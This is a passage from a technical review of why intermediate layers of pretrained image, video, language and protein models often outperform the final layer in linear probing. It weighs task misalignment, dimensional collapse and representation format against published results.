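The abstract reports a gain of more than 1% on the 100-class ImageNet, but the results table shows exactly one point. On CIFAR-100, removing the projector lost 3.5 points, and the penalty recovered 0.3 of them. The penalty visibly improved the spectrum on both CIFAR datasets, so this small recovery suggests that low rank is not the main reason a backbone trained without a projector does badly. Each setting has only one score, so differences of a few tenths of a point may also be noise.

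Their supporting analysis is a linear model of only the last two backbone layers and the projector, without activations, batch normalisation or shortcuts. Leaving out shortcuts is a serious simplification because DirectCLR depends heavily on one. In this model, when the input to the last layer varies in every direction, an output direction can collapse completely only if the weights map nothing onto it. Manna and colleagues also observe that the real input to the last layer varies very unevenly across directions, so output directions can nearly collapse without any such fault in the weights. They leave the cause of the collapse to future work.

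### Damage without lost rank

In the model that Gui and colleagues analysed, a linear projector can harm a probe by shrinking the direction that separates two classes, without removing any dimension. The contrastive loss has one term that pulls the two copies of a picture together and another that pushes different pictures apart. Stretching the class-separating direction lowers the first term, because the two copies point the same way more often once the loss has normalised their lengths. Shrinking it lowers the second term, because the pictures spread more evenly around the sphere.

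When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss moves a probe towards the boundary with the widest margin. Rescaling the space changes which boundary that is. In a frozen ResNet-18, the difference between two class averages lay almost entirely along the directions that a trained linear projector stretched or shrank most, so one projector can stretch some directions while shrinking others.

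### Training stability

Chaudhry offers a different reason to train with a projector: its curvature can push a network out of a collapsed state. For a representation of one number $z$ and a projector $h(z)$, the curvature of the loss is

$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\mathcal{L}(h(z)) = \mathcal{L}''(h)\,h'(z)^2 + \mathcal{L}'(h)\,h''(z).$$

With squared error, the first term is never negative. The second is zero for a linear projector, so the loss has no downward curvature that small steps could follow out of collapse. A smoothly curved projector can make the second term negative if the loss still has some gradient there. In experiments on CIFAR-10, networks with a smooth projector escaped from a nearly collapsed start, while networks with a ReLU projector, which is piecewise linear, stayed trapped unless they had batch normalisation or large training steps.

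This can't be the main reason the projector helps in SimCLR. SimCLR's own projector uses ReLU, and fixed linear projectors, which have no curvature, gave most of the benefit. Another of Chaudhry's theorems predicts that if training shrinks every direction that doesn't help the loss, a linear projector with $k$ outputs eventually confines the backbone to at most $k$ directions. The backbones that Gupta and colleagues trained with a linear projector had a rank of at least 1,173. Their count may include very weak directions, and training may have stopped long before the limit, but the prediction doesn't describe those networks.

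Optimisation affects how much layers differ. Bordes and colleagues trained two supervised ResNet-50s with projectors on ImageNet. One used a well-tuned recipe, and its validation accuracy varied considerably from layer to layer. The other overfitted, and its layers all gave similar accuracy. The tasks were the same for both, so misalignment alone can't predict this difference. But if the last layers mainly absorbed the damage from bad optimisation, one would expect poor training to make the layers differ more, and here it made them more alike.

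### Why rank cannot choose the layer

Collapse and shielding explain better than misalignment does why untrained projectors help, and why the transfer gap between intermediate and final layers changes when only the temperature or learning rate is changed.

These explanations fail when the downstream task changes but the network does not. In the SimCLR network that Bordes and colleagues trained on rendered scenes, the third block was best for the colour of the lamp and the fourth for the rotation of the object. Both probes used the same pictures, so each block had the same covariance matrix and rank for both tasks. No measure computed from the representations alone can therefore explain why the best block differed between the tasks. Rank also doesn't explain why the projector beats the backbone at capturing which objects appear together, or why pairing photographs by class reverses the gap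 on ImageNet. A gap can also occur without low rank, as it did with VICReg and LeJEPA.

Whether training with a projector helps may even depend on how well the pretraining and downstream tasks match. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), adding a projector seemed to lower the backbone's accuracy on artificially coloured handwritten digits, both for familiar kinds of images and for new ones. The backbone's output also contained more information about which kind an image was. The paper suggests that the projector learned to ignore colour, so discarding the projector removed an invariance that the downstream task needed. If a projector only prevented collapse, it should have helped here too. The result comes from one synthetic dataset, and the paper says it may not hold for real images.

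### Combining the accounts

Misalignment and collapse are compatible if they explain different parts of the problem. The pretraining task determines which features the loss rewards, and training dynamics determine how strongly each layer suppresses other features, with the strongest suppression near the loss. The downstream task determines whether that suppression hurts downstream performance. Gupta and colleagues propose a similar account, in which a projector selects the directions the loss acts on and so protects the other directions from badly chosen augmentations.

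Jing's growth equations and the balanced layers that Xue and colleagues assumed both come from the fact that training a linear network preserves the difference $W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$. Jing used this to show that weak directions grow more slowly, and Xue and colleagues added a downstream label to work out when the slower growth matters.

An experiment could separate the contributions by training SimCLR with each rule for choosing positive pairs, with and without a projector, and probing every layer. If the projector only prevents collapse, it should improve the backbone by about the same amount under every rule. If it protects the backbone from a mismatched loss, its benefit on ImageNet should shrink when positive pairs come from the same class.

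## Surveys of pretrained image and video encoders

Researchers built most of the networks discussed so far for a particular experiment. Surveys instead probe the public models that people reuse, which are usually larger and trained on far more data. A survey can show how much using an earlier layer helps in practice, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because two public models usually differ in architecture, data and pretraining task at once.

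### Fifteen image models

In November 2026, Odonnat and colleagues reported nearly 90,000 probes of 15 image models, each tested on 18 classification datasets. The models have between 22 million and 7 billion parameters and belong to four families. The ViT models learned to predict ImageNet-21K labels. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned without labels, by matching the outputs of a teacher network. AIMv2 learned to predict image patches and text in sequence.

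These models are transformers that cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector. In every block, an attention step first moves information between patches. A *feedforward network* then processes each patch separately by expanding its vector, often to four times its length, applying a nonlinear function and compressing the result back to the original length. The researchers probed eight points in each block, which makes 192 points in a 24-block model. At each point they averaged the vectors over all patches and fitted a logistic regression.

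Their baseline is the usual choice, the residual stream after the last block. Write $\mathrm{acc}(\ell,m)$ for the accuracy at point $m$ of block $\ell$, with $s$ for the residual stream and $L$ for the last block. They measured three gains:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{\ell}\,\mathrm{acc}(\ell,s) - \mathrm{acc}(L,s),$$

$$G_{\text{module}} = \max_{m}\,\mathrm{acc}(L,m) - \mathrm{acc}(L,s),$$

$$G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell,m}\,\mathrm{acc}(\ell,m) - \mathrm{acc}(L,s).$$

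$G_{\text{layer}}$ changes only the depth, $G_{\text{module}}$ only the point within the last block, and $G_{\text{joint}}$ both.

The joint gain reached about 10 points. In the 307-million-parameter version of each family, it averaged 4.4 points for ViT, 2.4 for DINOv2, 1.8 for AIMv2 and 1.7 for DINOv3. Changing the point within the last block generally helped more than changing the depth. The *activation*, the expanded vector just after the nonlinear function, was best in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only 5.9% for the residual stream at any depth.

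| Where the probe reads | Average share of the joint gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, best block | 31.9% |
| Activation, last block | 41.9% |
| Activation, best block | 78.1% |

Even when the probe reads the activation, moving from the last block to the best one nearly doubles the share recovered, so depth still matters. Fu and colleagues found something similar in networks for brain recordings, where summarizing the last layer better helped and switching to a different layer helped further.

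All three gains are measured at the place that scored best on the test images, so they can't be negative and they include some luck. Several of the test sets have only about 2,000 images, so a gain of a point or less on those may be chance. Chance can't explain the gains of 4.1 to 8.4 points that the four 307-million-parameter models made on Quickdraw, a collection of simple line drawings with 34,500 test images.

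### Reading inside the last block

The strong results from the last block's activation are awkward for the misalignment account, because this vector comes almost at the very end of the network. Let $\bar r$ be the residual stream before the last feedforward network, $\bar a$ the activation and $W_2$ the matrix that compresses it, with bars for averages over patches. Leaving out constants and fixed rescaling, the output of the block is

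$$\bar x = \bar r + W_2\,\bar a.$$

In the 307-million-parameter ViT, $\bar a$ has 4,096 entries and $\bar x$ has 1,024. $W_2$ therefore maps at least 3,072 directions of the activation to zero. A linear probe can use those directions if it takes $\bar a$ as input, but not if it takes $\bar x$.

This could be very small-scale misalignment, with $W_2$ acting like a linear projector that keeps the information that helps reduce the pretraining loss. But the format of the activation could also explain it, because a long nonlinear expansion makes many kinds of data easier to separate with a linear boundary, whatever the network learned before. On Food-101, a set of ordinary photographs of dishes, the 307-million-parameter ViT gained 8.8 points in all, 7.3 of them from reading the activation in the last block.

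The activation's length alone does not explain its advantage. The expanded vector is just as long before the nonlinear function is applied, but when Odonnat and colleagues probed it at that point, its average accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 points below the baseline in the four families. The activation's average accuracy was 0.4 to 2.3 points above the baseline.

However, this control does not rule out that the activation performs better because it has more usable directions. The vector before the nonlinear function is a linear function of a shorter one, so in the ViT its 4,096 numbers can vary in at most 1,024 independent directions. The nonlinear function removes that limit. A better control would randomly expand the final residual stream to the same length, apply the same nonlinear function, and probe the result.

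### Does the gain follow the mismatch?

The survey's main evidence for misalignment is that gains were larger on harder datasets. Odonnat and colleagues define a dataset's difficulty as the baseline's error, averaged over the 15 models, and take it as a sign of how far the downstream data lie from the pretraining data. Across the 18 datasets, difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the joint gain.

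But the baseline's error also sets the room for improvement. A probe that already scores 99% can gain at most one point, while a probe at 50% can gain fifty. Even if a better reading place removed the same share of errors everywhere, gains in points would rise with difficulty. Their accuracy figures allow a check. The next table splits the 18 datasets into the nine easier and the nine harder ones, for the 307-million-parameter models, and divides the total gain in each half by the total baseline error:

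| Model | Average gain, easier half | Average gain, harder half | Share of errors removed, easier half | Share of errors removed, harder half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 3.5 points | 5.2 points | 23% | 10% |
| DINOv2 | 0.9 points | 3.9 points | 13% | 11% |
| DINOv3 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points | 6% | 9% |
| AIMv2 | 0.6 points | 3.0 points | 9% | 9% |

Every model gained more points on the harder half of the datasets, but the share of errors removed rose only for DINOv3 and fell by more than half for ViT. RxRx1 distorts the results for the harder half somewhat, because these models correctly classify only 2% to 5% of its cell images, which span 1,139 classes. Without it, the shares for the harder half are 12%, 13%, 10% and 10%, which is still no general rise. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the greater room for improvement on harder datasets.

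Difficulty is also a poor measure of distribution shift. Aircraft consists of ordinary photographs, and it is hard because the network has to distinguish a hundred models of plane. Its joint gain in the 307-million-parameter DINOv2 was 6.5 points, compared with 0.8 for clip art, 1.8 for paintings and 2.8 for sketches. Aircraft also gained the most of these four datasets in DINOv3 and AIMv2. Large web collections contain plenty of clip art and paintings, so those images may be familiar to the self-supervised models. Either way, Aircraft differs from the other three in the fine detail its labels require. It was also the dataset on which the supervised ResNet-50 that Harun and colleagues probed lost the most by its last layer. A mismatch in what the network has to predict fits these results better than a shift in the images does.

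The largest DINOv2 gained 10 points on Aircraft, although it had the lowest baseline error in its family on that dataset. The gain grew as the error shrank, so room for improvement can't explain the trend.

### Corruption and pretraining scale

A second test avoids the circular measure of difficulty. The researchers trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on copies with five kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at three levels of severity. As severity increased, the joint gain rose and the best layer moved earlier. The larger gain again has two explanations, because corruption also increases the error and so leaves more room for improvement. But more room for improvement does not by itself move the best layer, so the shift to an earlier layer is better evidence that deep layers work less well on shifted images.

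Late layers may cope badly with noisy images because they are fitted to the pretraining task, but this result doesn't show that. Noise might grow as it passes through more blocks, or a probe fitted to clean images might generalise worse from a late layer. Probing a network pretrained on noisy images would help to separate these explanations.

The third trend concerns the amount of pretraining. If more pretraining makes it likelier that a model has already seen something like the downstream images, the gain should be smaller in models with more of it:

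| Family | Images seen in pretraining | Patches and other tokens seen | Share of baseline error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 1.3 billion | 0.25 trillion | 15.7% |
| DINOv2 | 1.9 billion | 1.75 trillion | 12.1% |
| AIMv2 | 12.3 billion | 3.15 trillion | 10.8% |
| DINOv3 | 4.1 billion | 3.90 trillion | 7.6% |

Here the trend holds whether gains are measured as shares of error or in points, but it depends on how pretraining is counted. Odonnat and colleagues counted tokens, and DINOv3 trains on ten crops of every image. Counted in images, AIMv2 had three times as much pretraining as DINOv3, yet it had the larger gain. The smaller DINOv2 and DINOv3 models were also trained to imitate the largest model in their family, so their amount of pretraining is hard to define.

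ViT may rank at the top for a simpler reason. Its classifier uses only one extra vector, the *CLS token*, which gathers information from the patches. The classifier doesn't use the last block's patch vectors, so the pretraining loss never acts on them. The survey left out the CLS token and averaged these patch vectors to get its baseline, so the baseline's weakness is little evidence that ViT's last layer is fitted to the pretraining task.

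### From "primary cause" to "observational"

Odonnat and colleagues based their March 2026 claim that distribution shift is the primary cause of the decline in deep layers on a single ViT with 86 million parameters and 11 datasets. They read the CLS token, so the objection about untrained patch outputs does not apply to their study. Whether the residual stream or the activation worked better also seemed to depend on the shift. On CIFAR-10, the residual stream reached 92.1% at its best depth and the activation 85.3%, but on CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise, the activation was ahead, at 63.4% to 59.8%.

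The November survey draws on far more data but describes its findings as only observational. It also shows that generalising from one network is risky. In the 86-million-parameter ViT, reading the last block's activation lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%, while in the two larger ViTs it raised accuracy by two to three points.

Caution about calling shift the primary cause is justified, because neither study compares its effect with that of other causes. The gains on Aircraft and Food-101 suggest that the labels and the format of the representation also matter.

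### Why studies disagree about DINOv2

*Layer by Layer* found that performance improves up to the last layer in DINOv2 and ViT, and that among vision models, only AIM, the predecessor of AIMv2, performs better at an earlier layer. It concluded that predicting the next element of a sequence causes this early peak. The November survey, however, found points within DINOv2 that perform much better than its last layer. Both results can be correct, because the studies used different data and took features from different parts of the network.

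*Layer by Layer* tested its vision models only on ImageNet, which was in DINOv2's pretraining data, and the November survey also found almost no gain on familiar kinds of image. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv2, the joint gain was 0.1 points on both CIFAR-10 and a set of flower species, against 8.4 on Quickdraw, where intermediate blocks clearly beat the last one in all four families. DINOv3 showed the same pattern, although its developers had reported that classification accuracy rises smoothly towards the last layers. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the activation, which *Layer by Layer* did not evaluate.

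DINOv2 had seen ImageNet's images in pretraining but never their labels, so the pretraining and downstream tasks differed in what the network had to predict. DINOv2 still did well on ImageNet, with no visible harm from this difference at the backbone output. One likely reason is that DINOv2, like DINOv3, trains with projectors, and users discard these most specialised layers afterwards.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, 2026) notes that DINOv2's developers found that joining the CLS tokens of several late layers can work better than using the token from any single layer.

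### Shifted data with the same labels

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, isolated distribution shift more cleanly than the surveys do. They probed public classifiers on a shifted version of their training dataset, with the same classes. In one dataset of coloured digits, for instance, the link between colour and digit changes after training. They compared the last hidden layer with the best earlier layer, which they chose using shifted images separate from the test set.

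With plenty of shifted images to train the probes, the best earlier layer changed accuracy by these amounts:

| Dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +16.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | +6.3 points | +1.3 points |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | +1.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Faces, accuracy on the worst-served group | +6.3 points | not reported |

These probes were trained and tested on the same kind of shifted image, so poor generalisation by the probe can't explain the gains. Nonlinear probes and a control for the length of the representation led to similar conclusions. The coloured digits show most clearly how features that fit the training data well can fit shifted data badly. Colour helps to predict the digit during training, which encourages the last layers to rely on it. Once the link between colour and digit changes, a layer that still represents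 shape separately from colour is more useful.

The vision transformers gained almost nothing under the same shifts, so the network's design or training seems to matter here, as it did in the public ImageNet models that Harun and colleagues probed.

Earlier layers also helped when the probes were trained only on unshifted images, by about 7 points on the coloured digits and 20 on a dataset of celebrity faces. Here a probe on the last layer may fail because it learns the same shortcut as the original classifier, so the result is weaker evidence of what the layer contains.

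### Perception Encoder

Bolya and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained a family of image and video encoders at Meta with a contrastive loss that matches pictures to their descriptions. They found that this pretraining task alone produces strong features for classification, answering questions about images, and spatial tasks such as object detection, tracking and depth estimation, but that the best general features are in intermediate layers.

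*Zero-shot classification* requires no new training. The user compares the model's output for a picture with its outputs for the class names and picks the closest. This is the same task as in pretraining, and it uses the end of the network by design. Depth estimation requires information that captions rarely mention. This information can still be read from a middle layer, which supports the misalignment account's third premise, that earlier layers keep what the last ones have lost or rearranged.

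The team then used two kinds of further training to bring the features to the output. *Language alignment* prepares the encoder to feed a language model, and *spatial alignment* prepares it for tasks that need an answer at every position in the image. The resulting models set a record of 66.0 on the COCO object-detection benchmark and scored 94.6 on questions about documents when combined with an 8-billion-parameter language model.

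So the last layer can carry such features when it is trained to. As with probing after fine-tuning, this doesn't show why those features were missing before. It does explain why *Perception Encoder* needed two alignment methods, since language and spatial tasks require different features and a single output would be a compromise between them.

### Combining and selecting layers

One can also use features from several layers rather than look for the best one. Head2Toe (2022), an early example, selects features from across a frozen network. Odonnat and colleagues cite its finding that intermediate features help more when the downstream images are further from the pretraining domain. Head2Toe also reported that the extra length of the combined representation did not fully explain the benefit.

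Ciernik and colleagues let a small attention module weight the layers. From each of $L$ layers they take the CLS token and the average over patches, which gives $2L$ vectors $h_j$. With one attention head, the combined representation is

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{2L} a_j W_v h_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top W_k h_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{2L}\exp(q^\top W_k h_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query $q$, and training on the downstream task sets $q$ and the matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$. On 20 datasets and three families of models, this beat a linear probe on the last layer by 5.54 points on average. The gains were largest for tasks unlike the pretraining data. The weights $a_j$ followed a similar pattern, with natural photographs drawing more on late layers and specialised or structural images more on intermediate ones.

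The misalignment account predicts this result, which, unlike the November survey's, does not rest on one best layer per dataset. But besides using extra layers, the module adds trainable parameters and averages over patches, so only part of the average gain of 5.54 points can come from the extra layers. The weights are also an uncertain guide to what each layer contains, because if two layers hold the same feature, the module can put its weight on either.

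Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, choose a few layers one at a time. At each step, after the first, their method picks the layer $\ell$ with the lowest score

$$\mathrm{Loss}_\ell + \alpha\,(1-\mathrm{Iso}_\ell) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Red}_\ell - \eta\,\mathrm{Tri}_\ell.$$

The loss measures how well the layer predicts what the chosen layers have missed. $\mathrm{Iso}$ is high when the representation varies about equally in all directions, $\mathrm{Red}$ when the layer repeats one already chosen, and $\mathrm{Tri}$ when the class averages lie far apart. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ set the relative weights of the terms.

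In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the layers chosen for recognising cars were middle layers with high rank and evenly spread variation. The selection score directly rewards even variation, so it would favour such layers to some extent anyway, which weakens this result as evidence that dimensional collapse is the reason to avoid the end of the network. Batra and colleagues attribute the weakness of final layers to specialisation or collapse without testing one against the other.

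They also found that selecting layers helps more in deeper models, much as the tunnel lengthened when Masarczyk and colleagues added layers. The November survey found no significant effect of model size on its gains. The two results needn't conflict, because models can differ in size without differing in depth. All four AIMv2 models, for example, have 24 blocks and differ only in other dimensions.

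### Video encoders

*LAYERSCOPE* compared layers in seven video and multimodal models. It trained probes on three datasets of human-action videos, using eight labelled examples per class, and measured how well the videos in one dataset cluster by class without labels. In six of the seven models, an intermediate layer beat the last one on at least one of these tests. The largest difference was in Gemma 4, where the clustering score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 higher at layer 13 of 42 than at the last layer.

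*LAYERSCOPE* also tested five of the same models on retrieval, which means finding the video that a sentence describes. It tried every pairing of a text layer with a video layer on two benchmarks. The best video layer was the last in seven of the ten cases and the second to last in the other three. In PE-AV Large, which was trained to match video, sound and text, the last video layer was best for retrieval, but the first was best for recognising actions in the UCF101 collection.

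Retrieval closely resembles PE-AV's pretraining task, so the misalignment account predicts this reversal. But the two tests processed the layers' outputs differently. The action recognition probe used a plain average of each layer's vectors. For retrieval, each layer's output went through the model's final normalisation and projection, which pretraining had fitted to the last layer. An earlier layer could therefore do badly at retrieval just because that projection does not suit it. Training a new projection for each layer would make the comparison fair.

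Results from the seven models also suggest that the rank of the representation plays a role. On average, the last layer scored 2.49 points below the best layer, while the layer with the highest effective rank scored only 1.43 points below it, even though choosing a layer by rank uses no information about the downstream task.

Qwen3-VL-Embedding and LCO-Embedding, which were trained to produce good embeddings, did best at or near their last layer. Gemma 4, which was trained to generate text, peaked much earlier. All three process their input with a transformer decoder, so the difference in training is a plausible cause. But they also differ in data and size, and *LAYERSCOPE* treats the comparison as descriptive. Probing one such model before and after its embedding training would show whether the best layer moves.

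## Models trained to predict or reconstruct their input

Some self-supervised models learn by producing part of their own input, such as the next word of a text, the hidden patches of an image or a missing amino acid in a protein. They are a sharp test of the misalignment account, because we know what the last layer has to do before we probe anything. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If $h_i$ is the last layer's vector for position $i$, the model gives token $v$ the following probability of coming next:

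$$p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_i) = \frac{\exp(w_v^\top h_i)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u^\top h_i)},$$

where $w_v$ is a learned vector for token $v$. Someone who wants to sort reviews into positive and negative rarely needs a guess at the next word.

The loss also depends on more of the last layer's output here than in SimCLR. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, $h_i$ has 4,096 dimensions and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the vectors $w_v$ almost certainly span all the dimensions of $h_i$. A narrow linear projector, by contrast, removes most directions of the backbone output before the loss is computed. If fitting the pretraining task closely harms transfer, the harm should appear in these last layers.

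### Pixels, patches and the discarded decoder

*Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020) introduced iGPT, a transformer that reads a low-resolution image as a sequence of pixels and learns either to predict the next pixel or to fill in masked ones. Linear probes often did best on layers in the middle of the network. The proposed explanation is that each position first gathers information from its surroundings to build a representation of the whole image, and later layers then use that representation to predict the next pixel. OpenAI's *Image GPT* reports 96.3% accuracy for a linear probe on CIFAR-10 using 1,536 iGPT features, against 95.3% for SimCLR with 8,192.

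Masked autoencoders also learn by predicting pixels, but when *Layer by Layer* probed the encoder of one on ImageNet, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. Its pretraining task and iGPT's are both far from classifying objects, so the size of the mismatch doesn't explain why their best layers are at different depths.

The likely reason is that a masked autoencoder predicts pixels with a separate decoder, while iGPT has to use its own upper layers. A masked autoencoder's encoder processes only the visible patches. The decoder then receives the encoder's output, together with placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixels. Users discard this decoder after pretraining, as they do SimCLR's projector. Taking features from the middle of iGPT likewise discards the layers that predict pixels. In a masked autoencoder with 24 encoder blocks and eight decoder blocks, the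 end of the encoder is three-quarters of the way through the pretrained network, so by this count it is also an intermediate layer.

He and colleagues got higher probe accuracy with an eight-block decoder than with a one-block decoder, which supports this explanation. Probing every encoder block in both models would test it more directly. If the explanation is right, accuracy should peak before the end of the encoder when the decoder is short.

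*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) varied the depth of the encoder and decoder in masked autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10. Adding layers to either one lowered the reconstruction error, but, as with changes to SimCLR's temperature, doing better on the pretraining task did not always bring higher probe accuracy. After fine-tuning, even a model with a one-layer decoder had high accuracy.

*Layer by Layer* instead attributes the early peak in AIM to *autoregressive* training, in which a model predicts each element from those before it. Two comparisons count against this explanation. Batra and colleagues cite studies in which middle layers also worked better for classification in networks trained to colour greyscale photographs, a task that need not be autoregressive. In the November 2026 survey, AIMv2, which is autoregressive but has a decoder that users discard, gained no more than DINOv2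 from reading its features at a better point in the network.

BEiT is harder to account for with the decoder explanation. It predicts masked patches without a separate decoder of this kind, yet its accuracy also rose up to the last layer. Some public versions of BEiT had further training on image labels, which would favour the last layer regardless.

### Compression in language models

The main experiments in *Layer by Layer* use text. The models include Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; Mamba, which replaces attention with a recurrent design; and BERT, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. The 32 tasks test *embeddings*, single vectors that each represent a whole text. Ten tasks involve classification, nine involve rating how similar two sentences are, and the rest involve clustering, ranking or matching texts. Averaged over the tasks,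 the best layer beat the last by 2% to 16%, and it was often near the middle of the network.

The proposed explanation rests on how widely the token vectors within one text spread out. Put these vectors in the rows of a matrix $Z$, let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, and let $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$. The *prompt entropy* is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If every token has the same vector, only one eigenvalue is nonzero and $S = 0$. If $n$ tokens have orthogonal vectors of equal length, $S = \log n$.

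In Pythia, prompt entropy dips in the middle layers. The dip deepens during training and is more pronounced in larger models. *Layer by Layer* interprets this as the middle layers discarding low-level noise and keeping the information that matters. In a 2025 talk on the paper, its first author, Oscar Skean, reported that picking the layer with the lowest entropy, which requires no labels, improved performance by 5% to 10%.

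Both explanations can be true, since compression could make the middle layers better while misalignment makes the last ones worse. The rise in entropy after the dip fits the misalignment account, because a model that predicts a different next token at each position needs a different vector at each position. *Layer by Layer* also mentions that the last layer can become overly specialised to the pretraining task.

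BERT is the main difficulty for the compression explanation, because its entropy stays high throughout the network but an intermediate layer still beats the last one. The supporting correlations are weak evidence of causation, because they are computed across the layers of a single network, where many quantities change together with depth. The measures that correlated best with performance also differed between models. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the best was DiME, which compares altered copies of the same text with random pairs of texts. In BERT, the best were LiDAR, which measures how tightly altered copies cluster, and the entropy of the average vectors of different texts. Like rank in image networks, these measures can't explain why the best layer would differ between tasks.

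### Depth and format in nine language models

Odonnat and colleagues included language models in their November 2026 survey. They ran more than 54,000 probes on three sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, ranging from 1 to 12 billion parameters. The 24 tasks involve classifying texts in 31 languages, mostly by topic or sentiment.

The best point within a block was nearly always the normalised input to the feedforward network. For a token whose residual stream holds the numbers $x_1,\dots,x_d$ after the attention step, this input is

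$$\tilde x_j = \frac{g_j\,x_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}},$$

where the $g_j$ are learned weights. Accuracy at this point, averaged over the tasks, peaked between 50% and 70% of the network's depth. The peak was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in the other two families. Odonnat and colleagues therefore tested a fixed depth of 60%:

| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalised input, 60% depth | Best point anywhere |
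|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | 56.1% | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | 56.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | 59.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 61.7% | 63.1% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

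Moving to 60% depth on the residual stream gained only about 0.5 points on average, but lost 1.1 points in the smallest Llama. The normalised input at the same depth gained 2.4 points on average.

The two vectors at 60% depth come from the same block and differ only by the normalisation and the output of one feedforward network. The two-point difference between them is unlikely to come from a mismatch between tasks, and the format of the vectors is a more plausible reason. The probe's input is an average over all tokens, so a few very long vectors can dominate it, and normalising makes the tokens count more equally. The probes were also trained on only 8 to 16 examples per label, with a fixed penalty on large weights and at most 100 training steps, which makes them sensitive to the scale of their input. Odonnat and colleagues rescaled every feature to the same variance before probing the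 vision models, but they describe no such step for the language models.

Depth still matters when the format is fixed. In all nine models, the normalised input did better at an intermediate layer than at the last one. In eight of them, the best depth of the residual stream gained at least as much as any point within the last block, but it recovered only 39% of the joint gain on average. Most of the gain therefore requires using an earlier block.

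### Which texts an earlier layer helps with

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the changes from the last layer's residual stream, averaged over the nine models:

| Task | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalised input, 60% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Polish reviews | +8.9 points | +10.9 points |
| Sentiment of Bulgarian store reviews | +6.1 points | +8.9 points |
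| Sentiment of Hindi reviews | +4.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Encyclopaedia topics | −2.2 points | +0.5 points |
| Sarcasm in Korean | −3.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Topics of tweets | −4.7 points | −2.2 points |
| Italian court cases | −5.4 points | +1.2 points |

The misalignment account can explain much of this pattern. A text's topic strongly affects which words come next, so predicting them should keep the topic easy to read at the last layer, while the writer's opinion affects fewer of those words. But this interpretation was made after the results were known, and sarcasm does not fit it well. Measuring how much each label helps predict the next token would allow a proper test, because that measure would not depend on which layer worked best.

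Reading an earlier layer also doesn't always make up for training on a more suitable task. At 60% depth, Gemma 3 12B averaged 64.2%, almost the same as the 64.4% of EmbeddingGemma, a model that Google derived from Gemma 3 and trained to produce embeddings. On the sentiment of financial news, though, Gemma 3 12B scored 64.2% and EmbeddingGemma scored 86.5%. Even at its better layer, the larger model evidently represented sentiment in a form that a small probe could not use well.

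### Which protein tasks improve with depth

Most protein language models learn by predicting masked amino acids in a protein's sequence. *Pretrained protein language model transfer learning* (2022) found that middle layers can be as effective as later ones for predicting a protein's properties, and attributed this to a mismatch between the pretraining and downstream tasks.

In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) examined the idea in 370 experiments. They probed every layer of two families of models, the ESM transformers and the CARP convolutional networks. As baselines, they used the raw sequence, networks with random weights and networks with shuffled pretrained weights. They called a downstream task *aligned* with pretraining if the pretrained features beat these baselines and the results kept improving as pretraining improved. They tested the second condition with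 larger models, deeper layers and longer training.

| Downstream tasks | Pretraining helps | Deeper layers and longer pretraining help further |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure (three test sets) | Yes | Yes |
| Location in the cell, melting temperature, three tests on mutated proteins | Yes | No |
| Two harder tests on mutated proteins | No | No |

Secondary structure is the local shape of the chain, described by whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or a coil. Performance on the five tasks in the middle row improved mostly in the first three to five layers and then generally levelled off, even in models with more than 30 layers. The best fully fine-tuned models did better, so there was still room to improve.

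This definition of alignment includes improvement with depth, so alignment cannot explain that improvement. The training checkpoints give separate evidence. As CARP became better at filling in amino acids, its features improved for secondary structure but not for the five other tasks. Earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues also give an independent reason to expect a match with structure. They found that these models learn which positions in a protein evolve together, and such positions carry information about the protein's shape.

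Model size was a misleading sign of alignment. Larger models did better on three of the five tasks where performance levelled off, but on two of those three, networks with random weights improved by similar proportions as they grew.

The pattern was much the same in transformers and convolutional networks, which is evidence against the idea that the best depth depends only on the architecture. However, as in the small networks that Imani and colleagues trained, the levelling off of downstream performance in the late layers does not show that their fit to pretraining hurts it.

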